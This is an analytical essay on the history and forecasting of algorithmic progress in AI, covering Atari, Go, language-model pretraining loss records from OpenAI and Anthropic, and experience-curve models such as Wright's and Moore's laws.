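A harder version of the test, Atari 100k, gives an agent about two hours of play on each of 26 games. Developers can't improve their results by collecting more experience, so any gains come from improvements in algorithms and in the use of compute.

SimPLe, the agent that came with the benchmark in 2020, had a mean score of 33% of the human level and a median of 13%. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists seven successors that, like SimPLe, learn a model of the game and practise inside it. Their mean scores range from 96% to 146%, and the newest agent's is 134%. Their medians range from 29% to 58%, and the newest agent's is 51%, the same as that of the first one listed. Recent agents have raised the mean by doing extremely well on a few games, while scores on the typical game have hardly improved.

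Agents that don't learn a model of the game show a similar slowdown. BBF, the strongest of these in 2023, was still the starting point for new work in late 2026. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, 2026) combined five copies of BBF and raised its score from 0.84 to 0.96 of the human level, averaged over the middle half of results, using eight times as much compute. Making a single BBF network about five times larger took 14 times as much compute and lowered the score to 0.72. They ran every version with less training per frame than BBF's best setting, so the absolute scores understate what BBF can do.

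Atari 100k is the clearest case here of a method's progress slowing while its benchmark still had room for improvement. Researchers may have run out of ideas or moved to other problems, and the published scores don't show which.

### Go and other board games

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after which human opponents were no longer a useful measure of progress. Its successors learned only by playing against themselves, and much of the later progress was in reducing the compute required. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero about a year later with an eighth of the compute. They caution that this gain was the work of one group over a short period, unlike the record in image recognition.

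The largest documented reduction in computation came from outside DeepMind. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, which used about 50 times less computation than comparable programs. After training for 19 days on fewer than 30 chips, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero that had trained for two weeks on thousands of chips. Some of KataGo's improvements are specific to Go, but Wu reports that much of the reduction came from general ones.

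KataGo's developers then used far more compute to make it stronger. The program surpassed ELF after 513 GPU-days of training, while later versions trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, or 29 times as long, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Seven years after its release, KataGo was still the main reference point for low-budget work. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) calls it the closest practical precedent but notes that techniques that save compute in Go may not do so in chess.

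*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength depends on compute when the algorithm stays the same. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex can be played on boards of any size. An existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which gives the strength scale a true maximum on those boards.

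Each training run followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off. Across all runs, the best result at each amount of compute rose in a nearly straight line, by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of games. The slope was the same on every board size, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

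Jones changed only the size of the network and the length of training, so the result is stronger evidence that RL can scale smoothly while individual runs flatten than a series of improving recipes would be. But it comes from a game, where exact grading is readily available and the program can generate unlimited practice by playing against itself, and RL on long agent tasks has neither advantage.

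### Language modelling

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach used for images to about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for about 58% of the combined growth, and its share rose over time, as it had in image recognition.

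The record shows no early burst followed by a slowdown. Ho and colleagues compared the rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020, and the later rate was always at least slightly faster, though the data were too noisy to reveal a modest change in either direction.

It is harder to say which inventions mattered. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and it largely replaced an older architecture called the LSTM. The March 2024 version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Later work cites a 60-fold reduction from the same project. Both figures treat the transformer's advantage as a single multiplier, an assumption that turned out to be flawed.

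### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, all the changes they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 at the smallest scale. Adding rough estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test raised that factor to 76, about 1/290 of the gain they were trying to reproduce.

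They found most of the missing gain by training at several scales. For both architectures, the loss falls towards a floor as compute C grows, but it falls along different power laws. If the distance from the floor is aC^(−α) for LSTMs and bC^(−β) for transformers, an LSTM needs f(C) times as much compute to match a transformer trained with C:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The saving, f(C), is the same at every scale if the exponents α and β are equal, and grows with compute if β is larger. For example, if β were 25% larger than α, f(C) would grow 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

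The experiments fit the second pattern. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At 2017 training budgets, the estimated reduction was about 77-fold.

A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data had a similar effect. An influential 2020 rule recommended models that were too large for their data, which wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones. At 2023 compute budgets, the new architecture and the better rule together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300, which is 88% of the total 3,360-fold reduction on a logarithmic scale.

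These figures account for most of the earlier estimate, but they are extrapolated a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Small errors in the exponents would change the result for 2023 considerably. It is also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 rule. Both studies of language models stop in 2023, before RL for reasoning and the faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026.

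### What slower compute growth would do

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. In the example, this design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If that factor grows at a steady rate between those two scales, it rises 1.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

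| Growth in compute per year | Time from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Yearly rise in the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 29% |
| 4 times | 8.3 years | 17% |
| 2 times | 16.6 years | 8% |
| None | never | 0% |

In this example, nobody invents anything after the first day, but algorithms would still appear to improve by 17% a year while compute grew fourfold. If compute growth slowed, this apparent progress would slow too. A forecaster who treated compute and algorithms as independent would expect algorithms to keep improving at the old rate, and so would overestimate progress.

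Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest how large the error could be. With compute budgets growing as they did from 2012 to 2023, algorithmic efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year. At a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions improve efficiency about 20-fold in total, or 1.3-fold a year. A larger fixed budget would preserve more of the gain, so 1.3 is a low estimate of what modern developers would keep.

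Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. A steep historical trend in measured efficiency can therefore continue even if next year's models are no better than this year's algorithms would make them.

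Davidson asks whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips. Scale-dependent algorithms make that less likely, but Davidson expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's rather than with those of a decade ago. In another invented example, a company's new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient when it also triples its training compute, and 2.5 times when it tests them at the old scale. About three-quarters of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, would remain if compute stopped growing.

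That conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it. There is already some evidence that gains in RL depend on scale, since allowing longer answers in the ScaleRL experiments improved results only in long training runs.

### How the cases compare

| Method | First two years | Main source of later gains | What ran out |
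|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks on ImageNet | 69% of the fall in error by 2017, or 45% on a logarithmic scale | Compute, with algorithms and data | The contest |
| RL on Atari with unlimited play | Quick gains, then a pause | Experience and algorithms, about equally | The human baseline |
| RL on Atari with two hours of play | Not measured | Algorithms | Possibly the method |
| Self-play in Go | Eightfold cut in cost within about a year | Algorithms and compute | Human opponents |
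| Language-model pretraining | No clear early burst | Compute, and algorithms that depend on it | Neither by 2023 |

In most of these cases, progress appeared to level off because of how it was measured. Costs kept falling or scores on a harder test kept improving, often for years. This counts against concluding from a flat benchmark that RL for reasoning has stopped producing gains.

But these methods matured while compute was growing unusually fast. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about eightfold a year. The compute used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing that fast once it has caught up with total compute, so its later gains would come more slowly than those that sustained image recognition and language modelling.

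### Why the record favours success

All of these methods are in the record because they worked. Researchers collect years of data on a method only if many people keep using it, and a benchmark becomes standard only if scores on it improve. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the problems attracting the most investment may be the ones where progress is already happening.

If half of all promising methods stalled within two years, and stalled methods were a tenth as likely as successful ones to receive a detailed history, 91% of those histories would be about successes. Readers who relied on them would badly underestimate the risk of a stall.

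Broader surveys find many more failures. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review by Sherry and Thompson of 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 papers, which grouped algorithms by the problem they solve. About half of the groups had improved little or not at all, while the rest typically improved at least as fast as Moore's law. Most of the algorithms reviewed were conventional, so the proportion may be different for machine-learning methods.

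Fisher vectors, a way of summarising the small visual features of an image, brought fast gains in the ImageNet competition and then stalled. Some of the best entries before AlexNet used them. A team from Xerox used them to cut its error from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, when it won. Another improvement of that size would have brought its error to 18% in 2012, but the team's error was 27.1%, and the best entry using Fisher vectors that year had an error of 26.2%. The winning error still fell to 16.4% because AlexNet used a different method.

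Something similar happened on Atari games, to a lesser degree. In 2017 researchers began training agents to predict the whole range of rewards an action might bring, instead of only the average. This distributional approach produced a rapid series of improvements, but Dorner finds that it played little part in new records after mid-2018, when leading agents used other techniques. It was still useful in 2019, when retuning Rainbow, an agent from the 2017 wave, produced some of the best results with very little training experience. Both examples show that a field can keep advancing after a particular method stops contributing. Forecasts for AI as a whole therefore depend less on RL than forecasts for RL itself do.

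Even without selection, four cases would be weak evidence. If the methods used for image recognition, Atari, Go and language modelling had been drawn at random, and all four kept improving for at least five years, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. The four cases are also far from independent, since all used deep neural networks and benefited from the same growth in computing power.

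## Can a mature method speed up again?

Pretraining is the oldest stage of language-model training, and the studies of its history stop in 2023. Its record since then is the best available test of whether a method can speed up again after years of use.

By late 2024 many AI researchers believed pretraining had stalled, and a year later Ord still assumed further progress would have to come from RL and longer answers. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) recalls arguing in 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, while RL got most of the attention. Outsiders could not check who was right because the leading developers rarely published their pretraining losses.

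### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes a base model as a compressor of text and argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Although the figures help competitors, Pachocki released them to encourage developers to use pretraining loss as a shared measure when setting safety limits.

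OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(probability) over all tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would score 0.92.

OpenAI's test text is a fixed set of code that it took from its own codebase and held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the first two losses in the table, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the others. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

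| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | not released | 0.732 | 48% |

The loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. The belief that pretraining had stalled therefore fairly described most of OpenAI's products, but not the method itself, because GPT-4.5, a larger base model, had already lowered the loss to 0.876 in early 2025. OpenAI kept building its reasoning models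 on the older base.

In 2026 the loss fell by about 0.14. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so roughly the first fifth of that fall only regained a level OpenAI had reached a year earlier, and the rest was new progress. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

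### METR's two-line fit

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models. Their analysis, done for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the internal model. The first line starts in 2022 and falls by about 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

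That ratio depends heavily on the rate during the slow period. At 0.022 a year, the line falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08. The slow rate therefore averages one large step in early 2023 with almost three years of almost no improvement. The 2026 models may be a second large step. Nine months of data after the break is too little to distinguish a step spread over a year from a lasting change in slope.

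A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in progress. 机器之心 reports that METR observed less acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which suggests that the relationship between loss and capability is unstable. Much progress happens with no change in loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that this accounts for about half of the progress in the open models it studied.

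### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how the company measured loss. Recent models train with more focus on code than older ones did, so they could have become much better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much on other text. The concern is realistic, because Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as something developers tune.

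Ivanov tested it on 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. The three losses correlated strongly, and the estimated relationship between loss, release date and capability stayed about the same whichever one Ivanov used.

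This makes a pure artefact less likely, but doesn't rule one out in OpenAI's chart. Each of Ivanov's three mixtures combined three datasets, and losses on single datasets did not always correlate as strongly. OpenAI's test text comes from one company's codebase, so it resembles a single dataset more than a mixture. Mowshowitz, who doubts Ord's explanation, adds that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

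A second possible distortion comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer turned the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token would then cover more text and be harder to predict, so the average loss per token would rise even if the model predicted the text equally well. Measured per GPT-4 token, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859.

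An error of that kind would hide real progress in 2024. Correcting it would make the slow stretch steeper and reduce the sevenfold ratio, but the fall in 2026 would remain. A tokenizer change could explain the later break only if OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again at about that time and failed to correct for it.

Other technical choices can also change the loss. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan lists several that would make a base model's loss look worse without making the model worse after RL, such as a different schedule for reducing the learning rate at the end of pretraining. He raises them as ways developers could get around a limit on loss, but the same choices could also shift the points on a historical chart without anyone intending it.

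Measurement problems probably affect how large the break appears more than whether it appears at all. The models after the break also produced new mathematics, which a better fit to OpenAI's coding style would not explain.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

The break is surprising because pretraining has well-established diminishing returns. With a fixed recipe, the gap between the loss and its floor is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one.

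For example, suppose the floor is 0.50, the loss starts at 1.00 and α is 0.1. If compute grows fourfold a year, the distance to the floor shrinks by 13% a year. The loss falls by 0.065 in the first year, 0.056 in the second and 0.049 in the third. With steady exponential growth in compute, the curve slowly flattens over calendar time, but OpenAI's curve steepened.

Better algorithms and data can be included by counting effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from them. If the power law still holds, a loss that falls 7.1 times as fast needs the logarithm of effective compute to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. The result depends on the starting rate:

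| Growth of effective compute before the break | Growth needed after it | Total over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | about 140-fold a year | about 40-fold |
| 4-fold a year | about 19,000-fold a year | about 1,600-fold |

Because OpenAI reused one base model for much of the slow period, the first row is probably closer to what happened. Even so, no developer's supply of chips grows 140-fold in a year. OpenAI must have moved chips to pretraining from other uses, made its pretraining much more efficient, or both.

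### A backlog released at once

The LessWrong user gw thinks that publicly known facts explain most of the break in METR's chart (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). gw first points to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining during the two years before 2026. Around March 2026, close to the break, OpenAI had a new model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

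gw infers that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research in one go. It then had far more computing capacity than its previous base models had used, and could scale up in several quick steps. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart. Outsiders usually put the length of a very large training run at three to four months, so the dates leave room for this sequence. gw doesn't claim that the account is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

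A rough calculation supports the idea. If compute grows fourfold each year, it grows 16-fold in two years. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, which adds a factor of 8 over the same period. A company that had missed both gains and then caught up would increase its effective compute about 130-fold, which is more than enough for the first row of the table but far too little for the second.

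Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the same mechanism in a hypothetical case where developers agree to cap pretraining loss but keep doing research. Unused improvements would accumulate, and a company that later abandoned the cap could catch up very quickly, perhaps to near the original trend. OpenAI's technical failure could have had the same effect as an unintended cap.

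If gw is right, the fast rate should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The average over the standstill and the catch-up would then be a better guide to the future than the rate in either period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.15 in three years and eight months, or about 0.04 a year. That is almost twice METR's slow rate and about a quarter of its fast one.

The account relies on an executive's description of a new product and on outsiders' guesses about training dates. It also doesn't establish how much of the unused research was ordinary. A single discovery in early 2026 that fixed OpenAI's pretraining and made it more efficient could have produced much the same chart.

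### Anthropic's loss record

Training losses from a second company can help separate these explanations. If a general advance in pretraining caused the break, other leading developers should show a similar one, but they need not if the cause was a backlog at OpenAI.

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's losses from Claude 1 onwards. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so we can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The ratio between an earlier and a later slope doesn't depend on the units.

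| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

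机器之心, which lists these values, describes the curve as markedly steeper in 2026, but the yearly rates only partly support this. The loss fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. It then fell by a total of 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which makes the last rate 0.031 a year, but Anthropic announced the model on 9 November, which makes it 0.022. The announced models therefore show at most a modest acceleration in 2026.

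The main evidence for an acceleration comes from the three internal models. Their loss fell by 0.013 between August and November, a rate of 0.052 a year, which is about three times the rate from 2023 to early 2025. But this comparison covers three models over three months, and a change of 0.001 in one model's loss would shift the yearly rate by 0.004. The August model's loss was almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which came out later, so internal models seem to reach a given loss before products do. Fitting one trend line to both kinds of model exaggerates the recent slope.

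Anthropic's record thus shows no break as large as OpenAI's in early 2026. This favours gw's view that most of the sudden change came from OpenAI's own circumstances. It is also consistent with a smaller, later acceleration at both companies. OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's best internal model is 0.012 below Fable 5.2, a difference that 机器之心 compares to the whole fall from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

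Larger training runs probably don't explain Anthropic's progress, since most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithms have improved so fast in recent years that they now account for most of the growth in capability. A developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That would show how much of the fall in 2026 came from a better training recipe.

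### How much AI contributed to the research

AI systems may have helped find these better algorithms. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The timing makes help from AI a weak explanation for the break at OpenAI. A model ready in about March 2026 must have relied mostly on research from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were less capable. AI help is a more plausible explanation for the improvements later in 2026, and Pachocki expects its largest effect to come later still. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises his view that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

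The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company can use up a backlog only once, whereas AI assistance could grow as models improve.

### Better data or better models?

Neither company has disclosed which changes lowered its losses, but public recipes offer partial evidence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 data.

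The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo-2's, an openly published model's recipe with better optimisers, normalisation and other components. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and researchers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

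Patel and Han compared their models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated some runs to reduce the noise. They could not use loss, because a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data. Ord's objection to OpenAI's chart rests on the same problem.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from new data without the new recipe. A simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

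These runs used about 330,000 times less compute than DeepSeek-V3, and the balance may be quite different at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, so 3.7 could greatly understate the value of the newer recipes at the frontier. Patel and Han think the main value of model research may have been to make larger training runs possible at all, by preventing crashes, memory shortages and unstable learning. Experiments on a few chips can't measure that benefit.

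The figure for data may be too high for large models. A small model performs worse when low-quality text takes up some of its limited capacity, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers must repeat it many times. This is a bigger problem for frontier developers, because they train on up to 100 times more data than would minimise training cost, to make the finished models cheaper to run.

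If data was the main source of progress, pretraining could stall when developers run out of it. The internet is growing too slowly to keep up, and filtering can extract only so much from a fixed collection. Developers already use synthetic (model-generated) data, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works. They say they have no active reason to expect a stall.

Data work may also be unusually easy to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt observed that many past improvements in datasets were the kind that automated researchers could find by training several models on different data and keeping whatever works best. Patel and Han's data end in 2025, so they can't explain the break of 2026, but they make it plausible that two years of work on datasets could produce a large gain once a company used the results in a full-sized training run.

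### What age does to returns

A method's yearly returns can rise again as it ages, as they did with pretraining. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.006 in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and by more than twenty times as much in 2026. Returns to compute under a fixed recipe can keep diminishing throughout, while returns per year rise or fall with the compute, data and ideas that developers put in. Those inputs can come in bursts, especially at a single company.

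The same could happen to RL. A year of slow gains might mean that developers lacked good environments or a strong enough base model, and gains could speed up again once they had them. The better base models of 2026 may already be having this effect, since Shen and colleagues found that RL improves a model faster when its pretraining was better. But one revival doesn't show that revivals are common. Pretraining had exceptional funding and thousands of researchers working on it, and much of OpenAI's speed-up probably made up for an earlier failure.

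The next few releases will help show how much of the speed-up lasts. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at METR's fast rate, its released models will reach a loss of 0.70 by about April 2027. At the average rate since GPT-4, they will reach it around mid-2028. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

Policy may make the result harder to interpret. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and Pachocki has proposed industry-wide limits on loss. If developers adopt these limits, the curve could flatten in 2027 even if the method could still produce gains.

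## What do experience curves say about lasting improvement?

Pretraining sped up again when OpenAI put more compute, data and research into it, so its progress depended more on effort than on how old the method was. Manufacturing has a much longer record of how effort leads to progress. An experience curve plots the cost of making one unit of a product against the number of units made so far, and many of these curves have kept falling for decades. If RL behaves like a manufactured product, how long its gains last depends on how fast developers can keep adding experience.

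### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, introduced the experience curve to manufacturing in 1936. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted each aircraft's cost against its place in the production sequence on logarithmic axes, and the points lay close to a straight line. He had little data, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another, but later researchers found similar lines in shipbuilding, machine tools and semiconductors.

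A straight line on those axes means that

cost = a·x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first one and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, which is the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

A learning rate of 20% is typical and corresponds to b = 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11. Each doubling takes as many new units as all earlier production combined, so how quickly costs fall over time depends on how output grows. The table compares two factories with this learning rate. Each has made 1,000 units by the end of its first year, when a unit costs $100. One keeps making 1,000 a year, and the other doubles its total every year.

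| End of year | Total made, constant output | Unit cost | Total made, growing output | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $100 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80 | 2,000 | $80 |
| 3 | 3,000 | $70 | 4,000 | $64 |
| 4 | 4,000 | $64 | 8,000 | $51 |
| 8 | 8,000 | $51 | 128,000 | $21 |
| 16 | 16,000 | $41 | 32.8 million | $3.50 |

If a factory's annual output stays constant, successive doublings of its cumulative output take one, two, four and eight years. Its cost falls by 20% in the second year but by only 2% in the sixteenth. The growing factory's cost falls by 20% every year. The two factories' costs look the same for the first two years, and neither factory gets better or worse at learning from experience.

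Wright thought costs fell because workers became more skilled and faced fewer design changes, set-up time was spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that Adam Smith gave almost the same reasons why ten pin-makers who divided the work could make far more pins than ten working alone. Dividing work this way requires a large enough scale of production. The curve may therefore partly reflect the benefits of producing a lot at once, which are hard to separate from learning while output is rising.

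At the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber, the direct labour needed for each airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Wright's law fits the plant's record with a learning rate of 27.9%. But Boeing had begun to cut production and convert the plant to a newer bomber, and by December 1944 the hours had risen 39%, to 21,357. Wright's law can't account for this rise because it predicts hours from cumulative output, which never falls. Some of the earlier saving must have depended on a large, uninterrupted flow of aircraft through the plant.

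### Is it experience or time?

Gordon Moore's famous observation about computer chips suggests a simpler rule. In its general form, Moore's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces:

cost = B·e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. In the growing factory above, Wright's and Moore's laws both hold exactly. Sahal showed in 1979 that this is always so when total output grows exponentially. If total output grows as e^(gt), eliminating t from the two equations gives Wright's law with b = m/g.

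Lafond, Bailey and colleagues checked this on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). The table shows four of them. For milk, a performance measure replaces cost.

| Product | Yearly growth in total made | Yearly fall in cost | m/g | b measured directly | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 39% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
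| Wind turbines | 43% | 4% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 2% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 83% |

The pace of progress depends on how long total output takes to double as well as on the learning rate. Transistors improved quickly because they had a high learning rate and their output doubled often. Total output of wind turbines grew slightly faster than that of solar modules, but their cost fell about a third as fast. Milk has the highest learning rate in the table but the slowest progress, because its total output takes about a century to double at its rate of growth.

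The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of output changes. If that growth slows, Wright's law predicts slower progress, while Moore's law predicts progress at the same rate. There are few clean historical tests of this difference, because cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly production fluctuates. Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave it the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

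It is also unclear what causes what, because falling costs can raise output by making products sell better, just as rising output can lower costs. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

Forecasters of AI progress face the same choice. Extending the Epoch Capabilities Index forward in time is a version of Moore's law. Predicting that gains will slow once RL compute can grow no faster than total compute is closer to Wright's law. Both methods would have fitted past scores about equally well while compute grew steadily, so a good fit is little help in choosing between them.

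### How well such trends have predicted costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws for predicting costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past year, they fitted the laws to the data up to that year and forecast the cost in every later year. They dropped one law, which combined time and experience, because it fitted the past well but forecast erratically. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors in total.

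Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Under either law, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Accuracy varied far more between technologies than between laws. A law based only on each year's output gave less accurate short-term forecasts, which suggests that accumulated experience matters in addition to scale.

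Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used Moore's law alone and asked how fast its errors should grow. They treated each technology's cost as falling at a steady average rate with random yearly shocks. If the shocks to the logarithm of cost have variance K², and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

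K²(τ + τ²/m)

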